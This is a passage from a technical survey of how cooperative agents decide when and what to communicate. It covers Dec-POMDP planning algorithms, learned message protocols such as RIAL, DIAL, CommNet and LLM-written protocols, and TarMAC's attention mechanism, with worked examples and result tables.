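- If it heard "right" twice, it replies. The evidence cancels out, and the team listens again.

Roth compared three teams in 20,000 six-step games. One team shared every observation, and another used the algorithm. In the third, each agent had a 0.2 probability at every step of sending the observations it had not yet sent.

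| Team | Mean reward | Messages per game | Observations sent per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 7.14 | 10 | 10 |
| ACE-PJB-COMM | 5.31 | 1.77 | 5.13 |
| Random sending | −2.18 | 2.31 | 5.12 |

The algorithm and the random senders passed on the same number of observations, so the 7.5-point difference between them comes from timing. Full communication scored 1.83 points more than the algorithm but used about eight more messages, so it is better only if the penalty per message is less than about 0.22 points.

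With three agents and slightly less accurate hearing, the order was the same, with −3.00 for full communication, −4.93 for the algorithm and −7.07 for random sending. In a third test, two agents shared a broadcast channel and lost their data if they transmitted at the same time. The algorithm matched full communication at 5.23 while sending 7.6 messages instead of 18, but random sending did just as well at 5.26, so this test gives little evidence about whether the algorithm picks the right moments to communicate.

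### Why the agents wait too long

When both agents hear the same sound at the first step, a team that shares everything opens a door. Under the algorithm, both stay silent because each has to allow for a 42% chance that the other heard the opposite. The plan changes only when one agent has gathered enough evidence on its own, which usually takes one more round of listening. This caution also makes the reward vary less, with a standard deviation of about 20 points, against 28 with full communication.

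The scoring rule adds to the delay. V is the value of a team that communicates freely, so every score assumes that the agents will share all their observations from the next step onwards. This overvalues listening, because the agents will not in fact share what they hear next. Each agent also assumes that its team-mate is about to send nothing, so it misses cases where two messages together would change the plan but neither would alone.

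The agents also learn nothing from silence. If neither sends a message after two rounds of listening, each must have heard one sound of each kind, so the joint belief is exactly 0.5, but the shared tree still keeps all 16 leaves. Roth left interpreting silence for future work, because an agent would have to work out what its team-mate would have decided after every possible history.

The rule can also skew the evidence the team shares. Agents send observations that would change the plan and withhold those that confirm it, so a misleading run of sounds is more likely to reach the team than the ordinary sounds that contradict it. Roth warns that in some problems this could make the algorithm no better than communicating at random.

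### Choosing what to say

Sending every unsent observation makes sense if all messages carry the same penalty. In *What to Communicate?*, Roth, Simmons and Veloso (2006) studied what to send when communication is limited. The algorithm in Roth's thesis handles either a penalty for each observation sent or a limit of k observations every n steps.

An agent first checks, as before, whether sending all its observations would change the joint action. If so, it builds a shorter message by repeatedly adding the observation that most raises the score of the new joint action relative to the old one. It stops when the message would make the team switch or is full.

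In Roth's example, two agents don't know whether they are in Colorado or Wyoming, and must meet in Denver if they are in Colorado or Cheyenne if they are in Wyoming. One agent has seen a mountain, a sign for Old Faithful, a sign for Pikes Peak and another mountain, and may send two observations. The two signs are the most informative, but they indicate different states and cancel out. The procedure picks Pikes Peak and then a mountain, and the team heads for Denver.

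In the tiger problem, this reduced the observations sent from 5.13 to 3.66 per game with no loss of reward. In the Colorado problem, they fell from 12.0 to 6.4 without a significant loss, but the number of messages rose from 3.75 to 4.5. The number can rise because a message contains only the evidence for one conclusion, as in the example, where it omits the Old Faithful sign. A team-mate with contrary evidence may then reply and reverse the decision, so the first agent has to send what it held back. If each message carries a fixed penalty, sending shorter messages can therefore lead to a larger total penalty.

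Another part of the thesis relaxes the rule that agents act only on shared information. It considers Dec-MDPs, where the pooled observations reveal the state, and identifies situations in which an agent's best action does not depend on its team-mate. For example, two agents that must meet on a grid can each walk to the meeting point without communicating, and an agent has to ask where the other one is only when it arrives. On a three-by-three grid, this reduced the number of coordinates exchanged from 11.2 to 6.3 with no loss of reward. The method does not account for any penalty for communicating.

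### Separate plans between messages

*Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* divides the problem into the periods between communications. The agents exchange observations and thereby learn the full state, and each then follows its own single-agent plan until one of them starts the next exchange. Goldman and Zilberstein call this model a Dec-SMDP-Com. The "S" stands for "semi-Markov", meaning that the time between decisions can vary.

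At every exchange all agents see the state, so choosing the next pair of plans is an ordinary problem with full information. But a plan must specify an action for every situation the agent might meet before the next exchange, and the number of possible plans grows so fast that searching all of them is infeasible even on a grid with 100 squares. Goldman and Zilberstein therefore restrict the choice to a goal for each agent and a number of steps k, after which the agents exchange observations again. Their algorithm makes this choice for every state, in time polynomial in the number of states.

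The method assumes that the agents do not interfere with each other between exchanges. If they do, the loss is at most 2TΔ, where T is the number of steps and Δ is the most that one agent's choice of goal can add to the other's costs.

They tested it on two machines, one making cereal boxes and the other filling bags. Each machine costs one point per step for ten steps, and each box with a matching bag earns one point. The table shows the average results for machines that succeed in 20% or 80% of their attempts:

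| Success rate | Cost of an exchange | Free exchange at every step | Paid exchange at every step | Planned exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | −17.0 | −27.0 | −19.6 |
| 20% | 10 | −17.0 | −117.0 | −17.3 |
| 80% | 1 | −11.0 | −21.0 | −17.9 |
| 80% | 10 | −11.0 | −111.0 | −81.8 |

When the penalty for communicating rose to 10, the planned team almost stopped communicating if the machines were unreliable, but still made about seven exchanges if they were reliable. The result with reliable machines is poor because the game began with eight filled bags of one type in stock. The first machine could have made boxes for them without any messages, for a total of about −12.

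In a second experiment, two agents had to meet on a ten-by-ten grid where each move could fail. They always headed for the midpoint between their last known positions, so the planner only had to choose when they should exchange positions. It planned each exchange as if it were the last. When moves succeed 40% of the time, agents that start five squares apart exchange positions after four steps if the penalty for doing so is 1, and after nine steps if it is 10.

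At a 20% success rate and a cost of 1, the agents made 6.7 exchanges on average and scored −63.8. Agents that exchanged positions at every step for free made 31.4 exchanges and scored −62.9. The first group therefore scored almost as well with about a fifth of the exchanges. The difference in scores is too small to include the cost of the 6.7 exchanges, so the scores apparently reflect only the time taken to meet.

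The paper's comparison with silent agents, which score −104.9, is less useful because the silent and simulated agents evidently did not start the same distance apart. The silent agents' score was calculated for agents 18 squares apart. At a 20% success rate, agents that far apart need at least 45 steps on average to meet, even in constant contact, but the simulated agents in constant contact met after 31.

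### Messages without a fixed meaning

In all these methods, a message contains observations, and its meaning is clear from the start. Spaan, Gordon and Vlassis (2006), in *Decentralized Planning under Uncertainty for Teams of Communicating Agents*, gave their agents symbols with no preset meaning. Sending a symbol is part of an agent's action, and the other agents receive it as part of their next observation. A symbol gets its meaning from the sender's policy. If an agent sends symbol 1 only when it knows the goal is on the left, a teammate that knows this policy can infer the goal's position from the symbol.

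The planner improves one agent at a time. It holds the other agents' policies fixed, treats those agents as part of the environment and solves the resulting POMDP for the remaining agent. If the agents start out silent, they never start communicating under this procedure, because an agent gains nothing by sending messages that nobody responds to or by responding to messages that carry no information. Spaan and colleagues therefore begin with a protocol in which every agent always sends its latest observation. They let the agents adapt their actions to it, and only then let them drop messages whose benefit doesn't justify the penalty for sending them.

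In one test, two agents earn 10 points if they meet in "heaven" and lose 10 if they meet in "hell". They can find out which place is which by visiting a priest, for a penalty of 2 points. One agent visited the priest whatever the penalty for sending a message. If that penalty was 2 points or less, it told the other agent where to go. If the penalty was higher, the second agent went to one of the two places without knowing which it was, and the informed agent joined it only if that place was heaven.

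The second test was a game of tag on a three-by-three grid, where two robots search for a stationary opponent and must tag it together. When the penalty for sending a message was low, a robot sent a symbol when it found the opponent. The symbol did not contain a position, but the other robot knew its partner's search route and could work out the position from the time of the message. When the penalty was 0.05 points or more per message, the robots stopped sending, and the one that found the opponent waited for the other to arrive.

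Spaan and colleagues call these small demonstrations preliminary. Improving one agent at a time can stop at a mediocre solution, and the result depends on the designers' initial protocol.

### Sharing suggestions instead of observations

In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2024), each agent sends the joint action it would choose for the team. People often coordinate this way. For example, someone who suggests a restaurant implies that it is open and affordable without listing the evidence.

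Before the game, the planner solves one POMDP for each agent, as if that agent controlled the whole team but had only its own observations. It also solves the problem for a team that shares everything. During the game, each agent keeps a list of beliefs that its team-mate might hold. When the team-mate sends a suggestion, the agent deletes every belief under which the team-mate's policy would have suggested something else. If several beliefs remain, it uses the one that the most possible histories lead to. It then multiplies that belief by its own, state by state, and rescales the result to add up to 1 to estimate the joint belief.

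In the tiger problem over 50 steps, a team using the method earned 58.5 points, against 59.5 for a team that shared everything. The team earned 34.3 when one agent made all the decisions using only the sounds it heard itself, and −68.1 when each agent followed its own suggestion and ignored the other's. The method did less well where the same suggestion fits many different beliefs. In one version of the Mars rover problem, it earned 19.8, against 23.9 with full sharing. The gap closed when the agents also indicated which part of their policy had produced the suggestion.

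This method does not address when to communicate, since the agents send suggestions at every step, with no penalty for sending and no lost messages. Sending suggestions instead of observations shortens messages in problems with many possible observations and few actions. It does not in the tiger problem, where an agent has three sensible suggestions to choose from but only two possible sounds to report.

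### Growing trees and wrong models

Each step without a message multiplies the number of leaves in the tree of possible joint beliefs by the number of joint observations. The tiger problem has four joint observations, so ten steps without a message produce about a million leaves. An agent that alternately hears "left" and "right" may never have a reason to send a message, in which case the tree keeps growing.

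Roth's remedy is to keep a fixed number of sampled histories instead of the whole tree. The agents must use the same random numbers, or their samples would differ and they could choose different actions. With 500 samples, the team did clearly worse than with the exact tree, partly because an unlucky sample sometimes led it to open a door after each agent had heard only one sound. With 5,000 samples, its results were close to those with the exact tree. But the exact tree in a six-step game never has more than 1,024 leaves when the agents make a decision, so this test does not show how well sampling works on trees too large to keep in full.

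All these planners also need the correct probabilities. Kwak, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *Teamwork and Coordination Under Model Uncertainty in DEC-POMDPs*, point out that the models allow for uncertain events but assume their probabilities are exactly right. Suppose the agents in the tiger problem plan with a hearing accuracy of 0.7 when it is really 0.6. After two "left" sounds, an agent puts the probability that the tiger is on the left at 0.845, but the true figure is 0.69. Based on those two sounds, the agent expects opening the right door to bring 9.1 points, when the true expectation is −1.5. The agents still act together, because they all use the same wrong model, but they open doors too early.

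Kwak and colleagues proposed an algorithm that relies less on exact beliefs. An agent follows the plan and considers communicating only at trigger points, which occur when its own next action depends on what its team-mate has seen, or when its team-mate's next action depends on what it has seen itself. In the first case it has a reason to ask, and in the second a reason to tell. They compared this algorithm with ACE-PJB-COMM and another method on small problems, after distorting the true probabilities by varying amounts without the agents' knowledge. They report that theirs was often much faster and earned no less reward.

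## How agents learn what to say

Learning agents have no model to plan with, and the symbols they can send have no meaning at the start.

Suppose each agent in the tiger problem can send symbol A or symbol B. Sending A after hearing the tiger on the left would help only if agent 2 treated A as evidence about the tiger. At first agent 2 responds to both symbols in the same way, so agent 1's choice of symbol does not affect the team's reward, and training does not favour any code. While agent 1 sends symbols at random, agent 2 gains nothing by responding to them differently. Spaan and colleagues ran into the same deadlock in planning and avoided it by starting from a protocol that reports every observation.

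Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that if a sender tries a useful message and the receiver misreads it, the poor reward makes the sender less likely to try that message again. The agents get a higher reward only when they happen to use the same code at the same time, which is rare because there are so many possible protocols. In a riddle that the paper uses as a test problem, a warden brings one randomly chosen prisoner a day into a room with a light switch. The prisoner can leave the switch on or off for the next visitor, and can announce that everyone has visited. With four prisoners and ten days, each prisoner has 4⁸⁸⁵⁷² possible policies, a number with more than 53,000 digits.

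### Three methods from 2016

Foerster and colleagues (2016) proposed two ways to train agents to communicate. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), sending a message is an extra action, and agents learn its value from reward. Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) connects the agents' networks during training so that the receiver's error can be used to correct the sender. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) introduced CommNet, in which each agent receives the average of the other agents' internal vectors.

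| Method | What an agent's network takes in | What it puts out | What trains the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIAL | Its observation, its memory and the last messages it received | A value for each action and for each possible message | The team's reward |
| DIAL | The same | A value for each action, and a real number for each bit of the message | The receiver's prediction error |
| CommNet | Its observation and the average of the other agents' vectors | A probability for each action, and a new vector to share | The gradient of the team's reward, through the whole connected network |

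RIAL and DIAL both use Q-learning, in which a network estimates the value of each action and the agent usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate closer to the sum of the reward received and the estimated value of the next step. RIAL has separate outputs for actions and messages, so an agent with 10 actions and 16 messages needs 26 outputs instead of one for each of the 160 combinations. Q-learning normally reuses stored episodes, but Foerster and colleagues switched this off because team-mates' behaviour changes during training, so old episodes can mislead an agent.

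### One training step by hand

Foerster and colleagues explain the difference between their methods with a small game. Agent 1 sees a random bit s₁ and sends a message. Agent 2 sees its own random bit s₂ and chooses action 1 or 2. The team earns +1 if s₁, s₂ and the action add up to an even number, and −1 otherwise. Without a message about s₁, the team's expected reward is zero whichever action agent 2 chooses.

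Under RIAL, suppose that s₁ is 0, agent 1 sends A, and agent 2 ignores messages and acts at random. The reward is then +1 half the time and −1 the other half. Agent 1's estimate of A's value starts at zero, so its errors are +1 and −1 equally often and cancel out. The same is true of B, so although single episodes move the estimates up or down, on average agent 1 does not learn to prefer either message.

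DIAL can be followed with a very simple pair of networks. Let agent 1 send the number m = 0.1 when s₁ is 0 and m = −0.1 when it is 1. Let z be +1 if s₂ plus agent 2's action is even, and −1 if it is odd. Agent 2 estimates the reward as Q = 0.1 × m × z. Both values of 0.1 stand for random starting weights. The training error is (r − Q)², where r is the actual reward, and its derivative with respect to the message is

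−2 × (r − Q) × 0.1 × z

When s₁ is 0, there are two cases:

- If z = +1, the reward is +1 and Q is 0.01, so the derivative is −2 × 0.99 × 0.1 = −0.198.
- If z = −1, the reward is −1 and Q is −0.01, so the derivative is −2 × (−0.99) × 0.1 × (−1) = −0.198.

The derivative is the same whether the team won or lost, and its sign means agent 1 should raise m. When s₁ is 1, the derivative is +0.198 in both cases, so agent 1 should lower m. With a step size of 0.1, the two messages move from ±0.1 to about ±0.12, and agent 2's weight on the message also rises to 0.12. Repeated steps move the two messages further apart and make agent 2 rely on them more.

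RIAL's sender learns only whether the team won, while DIAL's sender also receives a derivative that depends on what agent 2 saw and did, so wins and losses no longer cancel out. That derivative would be zero if agent 2's weight on the message were exactly zero, but random starting weights make this very unlikely.

### Rounding and its results

The channel in these tasks carries only bits, but computing gradients requires real-valued messages. During training, DIAL therefore adds random noise to the message m and uses a logistic function to map the result to a number between 0 and 1. After training, the agents send 1 if m is above zero and 0 otherwise.

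The noise stops the agents from packing several bits into the decimals of one number, which rounding would destroy. It also drives messages towards the two ends of the range, where noise and rounding do little harm. In one test, each agent sees a handwritten digit and must guess its partner's, and telling ten digits apart takes four bits. With a moderate amount of noise and a one-bit channel, agents still packed extra information into it during training, and their performance fell to about 70% of its training level once messages were rounded. With a four-bit channel, this drop disappeared.

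In that digit game, with one bit per step, DIAL's agents learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL failed to learn. In the prison riddle with three prisoners, both methods found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. With four prisoners, DIAL did best when all agents shared one network, and RIAL with separate networks did no better than the no-communication baseline. Sharing a network helps because agents learn to send and interpret messages with the same weights. DIAL's main restriction is that training must pass gradients from one agent's network to another's, which is possible in a simulator but not between robots that learn separately.

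### Averaging everyone's vector

CommNet treats the whole team as one large network. Each of the J agents encodes its observation as a vector hⱼ(0), and the agents then go through several communication rounds before acting. In round k, agent j computes

hⱼ(k+1) = fₖ(hⱼ(k), cⱼ(k))

cⱼ(k+1) = [sum of hᵢ(k+1) over all other agents i] / (J − 1)

Here fₖ is a small neural network that all agents share, and cⱼ is what agent j receives, starting at zero. After the last round, each agent turns its vector into a probability for every action and samples one. The messages are deterministic, so the policy gradient can flow back through the averages to every sender.

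A receiver that gets only the average of its team-mates' messages can't tell who sent what. If two team-mates send (2, 0) and (0, 4), it gets (1, 2), the same as if both had sent (1, 2). Averaging also reduces a warning from one of nine team-mates to a ninth of its strength. Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that their agents partly worked around this by sending vectors close to zero most of the time, so that the few strong messages stood out.

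One test of CommNet draws five agents from a pool of 500 and has each pull one of five levers. An agent knows only its own number, and the reward rises with the number of different levers pulled. When trained by reward, CommNet agents pulled 94% of the levers on average, against 59% for agents that could not communicate. That baseline is weak, since five agents choosing at random would pull an average of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

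CommNet's traffic junction task later became a common test. Cars must cross a junction without colliding, but each car sees only the squares next to it and can only drive on or brake. With a recurrent network, CommNet had a collision in 1.6% of episodes, compared with 9.4% without messages and 8.4% with discrete symbols that agents learned through reward. On a larger map with four junctions, the rates were 22.5% for CommNet and 26.9% without messages. Individual runs varied by about six percentage points, so this gain is uncertain.

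Later systems have mostly replaced RIAL, DIAL and CommNet. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2022), in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication*, report that many of these systems, including TarMAC, adopted DIAL's idea of passing gradients between agents. Others kept RIAL's idea of training messages by reinforcement learning, especially where messages are discrete. CommNet's equal weights were replaced by attention, which weighs senders differently, and by gates, which let agents stay silent. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, included none of the three when they tested a new method against a range of communication systems.

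### Messages make training noisier

Even useful messages can make learning harder. Agents estimate the policy gradient from sampled episodes, so the estimate varies. Many systems also sample each message from a distribution the sender has learned, which adds variation for the receiver.

In *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025) studied teams whose critics exchange messages during training but whose actors never communicate. They proved that the gradient varies at least as much as it would with one central critic that sees every history and action, even if the messages contain everything the senders know. Suppose the central critic values a situation at 4, while a critic that depends on messages values it at 2 or 6 with equal probability, depending on which message the sender drew. The average is still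 4, so the gradient is right on average, but it has extra variance because the squared values average 20 instead of 16.

A second theorem covers noisy messages, where noise is a chance of confusing success with failure. Correcting for these mistakes requires scaling up every reward. If the true rewards are +1 and −1 and one in ten is misread, the corrected values must be +1.25 and −1.25, since 0.9 × 1.25 − 0.1 × 1.25 = 1. This makes the average correct but spreads out the individual values.

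The remedy adapts the usual step of subtracting an average from the critic's value. Zhu and colleagues derived the number to subtract, or baseline, that reduces the variance most:

b(hᵢ, m) = E[Q × S] / E[S]

Here m is the set of messages agent i has received, and the averages are over its possible actions. S is the squared length of the gradient ∇ log πᵢ, so actions that would change the policy more get more weight. Suppose an agent chooses action A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the critic values them at 10 and 5. The ordinary average is 9. With 9 as the baseline, choosing A raises the network's score for A by 0.2 units, and choosing B raises it by 3.2. The formula gives a baseline of 6, and then either choice raises the score by 0.8. The average update is 0.8 with either baseline.

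They added a second term that pulls each actor towards the actions its critic prefers. The critic learns from experience that actors without messages produce, and this term reduces the mismatch. The table shows the median percentage of successes in four battles from the video game StarCraft and two traffic junctions, for one of the two algorithms they modified:

| Task | Messages only | With baseline | With second term | With both |
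|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scout and ten attackers against one enemy | 2.9 | 27.6 | 1.5 | 42.9 |
| Eight units against nine | 29.2 | 49.3 | 25.6 | 70.9 |
| Five units against six | 22.2 | 70.3 | 33.2 | 72.8 |
| Six units against eight | 35.5 | 37.3 | 35.8 | 56.4 |
| Traffic, medium | 70.4 | 69.4 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| Traffic, hard | 58.2 | 61.0 | 60.1 | 64.2 |

The baseline accounts for most of the gain in the five-against-six battle, but in the six-against-eight battle neither change helps much without the other. Lower variance does not always improve results much. On the medium traffic map, the variation in gradient size between runs fell from 0.5 to 0.01, but success rose by only two points. The theorems also do not give the size of the extra variance. In the experiments, the algorithm in the table had more variable gradients than a leading method with a central critic in only three of the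 six tasks, while the other algorithm had more variable gradients than that method in five. These actors never communicate, so the results are only weak evidence about teams that exchange messages while acting.

### Learning messages by prediction

Another way out of the deadlock is to give the sender a goal that doesn't depend on the receiver. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida and Taniguchi, 2025) proposes MARL-CPC, where CPC stands for collective predictive coding. In this method, agents learn messages without any signal from the reward.

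Each agent has an encoder that turns its observation xᵢ into one of a fixed number of symbols, and a decoder that tries to reconstruct xᵢ from the symbols of all agents, **m**. Training maximises

E[log P(xᵢ | **m**)] − KL(Q(mᵢ | xᵢ) ‖ P(mᵢ))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the encoder more as its distribution over symbols, Q, moves further from a fixed uniform distribution, P. Each agent treats the others' symbols as fixed inputs, so no gradients pass between agents and each can train separately. A symbol therefore comes to represent an observation whether or not another agent responds to it. The receiver then learns to use the symbols through ordinary reinforcement learning.

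Yoshida and Taniguchi tested learned communication between agents with separate rewards, which takes the problem outside the Dec-POMDP. In one game, two agents each choose left or right and earn 1 for the correct side and −0.1 for the wrong one. Only one agent sees which side is correct, and it gains nothing by telling the other. Without useful messages, the other agent can only guess, so the pair's expected total is 1 + 0.45 = 1.45. Agents that learned messages as actions, as in RIAL, did no better than agents without a channel, while MARL-CPC came close to the maximum of 2.

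In a second game, a stationary agent sees where a reward lies buried on a four-by-four grid but earns nothing itself. Its partner has to dig up the reward without seeing it. MARL-CPC again clearly beat both alternatives. Yoshida and Taniguchi also replaced the trained agents' messages with random symbols or with zeros. Performance fell significantly in both games, so the agents depended on the messages. The random symbols are the better test, because the agents never received an all-zero message in training and might have performed badly just because it was unfamiliar.

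In a cooperative version of the left-or-right game, both agents earn 1 only if both are correct. Learning messages as actions worked there too, but training was slower and the final reward was lower than with MARL-CPC.

Reconstruction trains an agent to encode whatever it observes, whether or not it is important to the task. That did not matter in these games, because there were more symbols than observations. An agent describing a camera image over a narrow channel would have to leave most of it out, and this training objective does not favour the parts its team-mates need.

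### Protocols written by a language model

Bae and colleagues fixed the meaning of messages before the agents start learning. Their method, LMAC, uses a large language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by default) to write the protocol as a short computer program. The model's prompt describes the task and the meaning of each number in the state and in the agents' observations. The program computes messages from observations and has no trainable parts, so only the receivers have to learn. LMAC does not use the language model once the agents start training.

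The language model revises its program twice, using 5,000 recorded episodes:

1. Bae and colleagues train a separate network to reconstruct the full state from one agent's history, with and without the messages.
2. They measure how often each agent recovers each part of the state to within a set error.
3. The language model receives these success rates, and adds information that agents are missing.
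4. They repeat the measurement, and the model adds information that some agents have and others lack.

In the StarCraft task with one scout and ten attackers, the attackers must reach a single enemy together. The first program sent the enemy's position relative to the scout, which was not enough for attackers that could not see the scout and so did not know where it was. In one example of the feedback, messages raised an attacker's success at recovering the scout's vertical position from 38% to 98%, but horizontal position only from 52% to 64%. The first revision added clues to the scout's own position and its recent history. The second added a fixed reference point and the identities of the team-mates each agent could see. Across four StarCraft tasks that require communication, the average win rate was 68.5% with the first program, 77.8% after one revision and 82.9% after two.

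Bae and colleagues also used a harder set of StarCraft battles with random units and positions. All the methods in this table had the same amount of training, and the figures are average win rates in percent for three types of army:

| Method | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 61.7 | 48.4 | 34.8 |
| Every agent sends its whole observation | 18.4 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| TarMAC | 29.7 | 22.6 | 15.5 |
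| Every agent sees the full state | 64.8 | 56.4 | 40.1 |
| LMAC | 67.9 | 58.0 | 42.2 |

Sending every observation worked very badly, although in theory no protocol does better when messages carry no penalty. The extra information probably made a good policy harder to find, as in Liu and colleagues' grid test.

LMAC's lead over agents that see the full state probably comes partly from how it processes its inputs. It cannot come from better information, since the state already includes every unit's position and health. Each LMAC agent's network compresses its history and messages into a short vector, and an extra training term discourages that vector from keeping irrelevant detail. On the four tasks that require communication, removing this term cut the average win rate from 82.9% to 66.5%, a slightly larger drop than from undoing both revisions of the protocol.

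Other language models did almost as well as GPT-4.1, with average win rates from 79.8% to 81.9%. Shorter, vaguer task descriptions made little difference in the two tasks where Bae and colleagues tried them. The method needs observations whose parts someone can describe in words, so it does not yet work for agents that see only camera images.

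## TarMAC: attention decides whose message counts

CommNet gives every message equal weight in an average, so the receiving agent can't tell who sent what. In StarCraft tests by Bae and colleagues, agents that shared their full observations did worse than agents that shared nothing. TarMAC (targeted multi-agent communication) is a compromise between these approaches. Each agent receives every message, computes how much each should count, and passes only the weighted average to its policy.

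*TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2019) trained this system using only the team's reward, so nobody told the agents which messages matter. An earlier system, VAIN, had replaced CommNet's average with attention, but only to predict one step ahead from labelled examples.

### One step of the algorithm

All agents run copies of the same network. At step t, the following happens:

1. Agent j feeds its new observation and the combined message cⱼ(t) from its team into a recurrent network, whose internal state hⱼ(t) is a list of 128 numbers.
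2. From hⱼ(t), the agent computes a probability for each action and samples one.
3. From hⱼ(t), it also computes a message and broadcasts it. The message has two parts, a signature k of 16 numbers, which describes the kind of agent the message is for, and a value v of 32 numbers, which holds the content:

   (1) mⱼ(t) = [kⱼ(t), vⱼ(t)]

4. Each receiver computes a query q of 16 numbers, which describes what it is looking for. It compares the query with every signature by a dot product, meaning that it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It divides each result by √d, where d is the length of the signature, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

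   (2) αⱼᵢ = exp(qⱼ(t+1) · kᵢ(t) / √d) / Σₙ exp(qⱼ(t+1) · kₙ(t) / √d)

5. The receiver adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight:

   (3) cⱼ(t+1) = Σᵢ αⱼᵢ vᵢ(t)

The result enters the receiver's recurrent network at the next step. TarMAC divides the dot product by √d because dot products tend to be larger when the vectors have more entries. Without this division, long signatures could put almost all the weight on one message before the agents had learned anything.

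The indices are circular as printed, because the query for step t+1 comes from the state hⱼ(t+1), which depends on the combined message that the query helps to compute. A working program has to take the query from the state before the agent reads the message.

In TarMAC, a message sent at one step reaches the receiver's policy at the next. In the tiger problem with one decision left, the messages would be useless, because each agent would learn what the other heard only after the decision. In a longer game, the agents could listen once more and then act on sounds that are one step old.

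### One receiver by hand

Take signatures of four numbers, so that √d is 2, and values that are simply positions on a map. A receiver with the query (2, 0, 0, 0) weighs three messages, one of which is its own:

| Sender | Signature | Dot product | Scaled score | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-mate A | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (3, 8) |
| Team-mate B | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (10, 2) |
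| The receiver | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (5, 5) |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by this total gives the weights. The combined message is about (4.9, 6.3). A plain average would be (6, 5), so attention has moved the result towards A's position, but the result still isn't the position of any agent. Training can concentrate more of the weight on A by scaling up the scores. If they were 6, 3 and 0, A's weight would be 0.95 and the combined message (3.3, 7.7).

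A receiver's attention weights always add up to 1, even if no team-mate has anything useful to report. The receiver's own message is included, so an agent that needs nothing from the others can put most of the weight on itself. Das and colleagues found that including an agent's own message improved performance, especially when the agent had already reached its goal and only had to stay there.

### How training reaches the sender

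TarMAC's agents learn by policy gradient with a central critic, which takes in the internal states and actions of all agents.

As in DIAL and CommNet, gradients also pass from the receiver's network back to the sender's. If a different combined message would have made a good action more likely, the gradient adjusts each sender's value in proportion to its weight. In the example above, A's value receives 67% of the gradient and B's 24%. The gradient also adjusts the signatures and the query so that a helpful message scores higher next time. Because every weight is above zero, even an agent whose messages get little weight can learn to send something useful, though slowly.

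### What "targeted" means

In TarMAC, each sender composes a single message that all agents receive, and each receiver computes its own weights for the messages. Das and colleagues describe the agents as actively selecting whom to address, but a sender can influence the weights only through its message's signature. The signature can describe a type of recipient, such as cars travelling on the road from west to east, but the sender cannot address car 2 specifically.

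Targeting therefore saves no bandwidth. With the default sizes, every message has 48 numbers, so in a team of 20 each agent receives 912 numbers from the others in every round. A message with a weight of 0.01 uses as much bandwidth as one with a weight of 0.99. A receiver also has to compare its query with every signature before it can discount any message, although *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) presents TarMAC as an example of attention that saves agents from processing all incoming messages. Wittner considers the computation required for these pairwise comparisons substantial. In a team of 20, each agent performs 20 comparisons per round, for a total of 400.

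Das and colleagues point out that the design suits competitive settings poorly. A softmax weight can be very small but never zero, so some of an agent's private state always leaks to the others. An opponent could also ignore the weight and read the whole value vector, because the vector is broadcast to every agent.

The design works for teams of changing size because the same small networks produce every signature, query and value, and the sums in equations 2 and 3 can include any number of senders.

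### A second round before acting

Agents can also exchange several rounds of messages before their next action. After the first round, agent j merges what it received with its internal state:

(4) h′ⱼ(t) = tanh( W [cⱼ(t+1), hⱼ(t)] )

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, and tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. The agent computes a new signature, value and query from h′ⱼ(t), and the team repeats equations 1 to 4. The combined message from the last round becomes the input for the next time step. The designer chooses the number of rounds.

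In the first round, an agent's message can depend only on its own history, which includes messages from earlier steps. In the second, it can also depend on what the agent learned in the first. For example, a car that learns in the first round that another car is about to enter the junction can signal in the second that it will brake. A receiver gets only 32 numbers per round, however many team-mates have sent messages, so a second round with a new query also lets it pick out information that the first average blurred. If every agent could take in all observations in full, free messages would make a second round unnecessary, as Pynadath and Tambe's theorem implies.

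### Coloured shapes

Das and colleagues tested TarMAC in four environments. They averaged most results over five training runs with different random seeds and reported the standard error of the mean, which estimates how far the average might be off by chance.

In SHAPES, four agents move across an image of coloured shapes, and each must find a given colour. An agent sees a patch of five by five cells and its own coordinates. The team's reward at each step is the fraction of agents that are on their goal. One baseline has no channel, and another keeps the channel but averages the messages, as CommNet does. The table gives success rates in percent:

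| | 30 × 30, all seek red | 50 × 50, all seek red | 50 × 50, two seek red, one green, one blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 95.3 ± 2.8 | 83.6 ± 3.3 | 69.1 ± 4.6 |
| Averaged messages | 99.7 ± 0.8 | 89.5 ± 1.4 | 82.4 ± 2.1 |
| TarMAC | 99.8 ± 0.9 | 89.5 ± 1.7 | 85.8 ± 2.5 |

When all four agents seek the same colour, any sighting is relevant to all of them, so messages do not need to be directed to particular agents. Attention might help when the goals differ. In one episode with different goals, agent 4 started on red and needed blue, while agents 1 and 2 needed red. At the second step, agents 1 and 2 put their attention weight on agent 4's message. At the sixth step, agent 2 passed over blue, and agent 4 began to attend to agent 2 and later reached that spot. By step 21, all four were on their goals and attending mainly to themselves. Das and colleagues infer that the signature encodes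 the colour an agent sees and the value encodes its coordinates. The episode is consistent with this, but they did not test it by altering the signatures.

### Traffic

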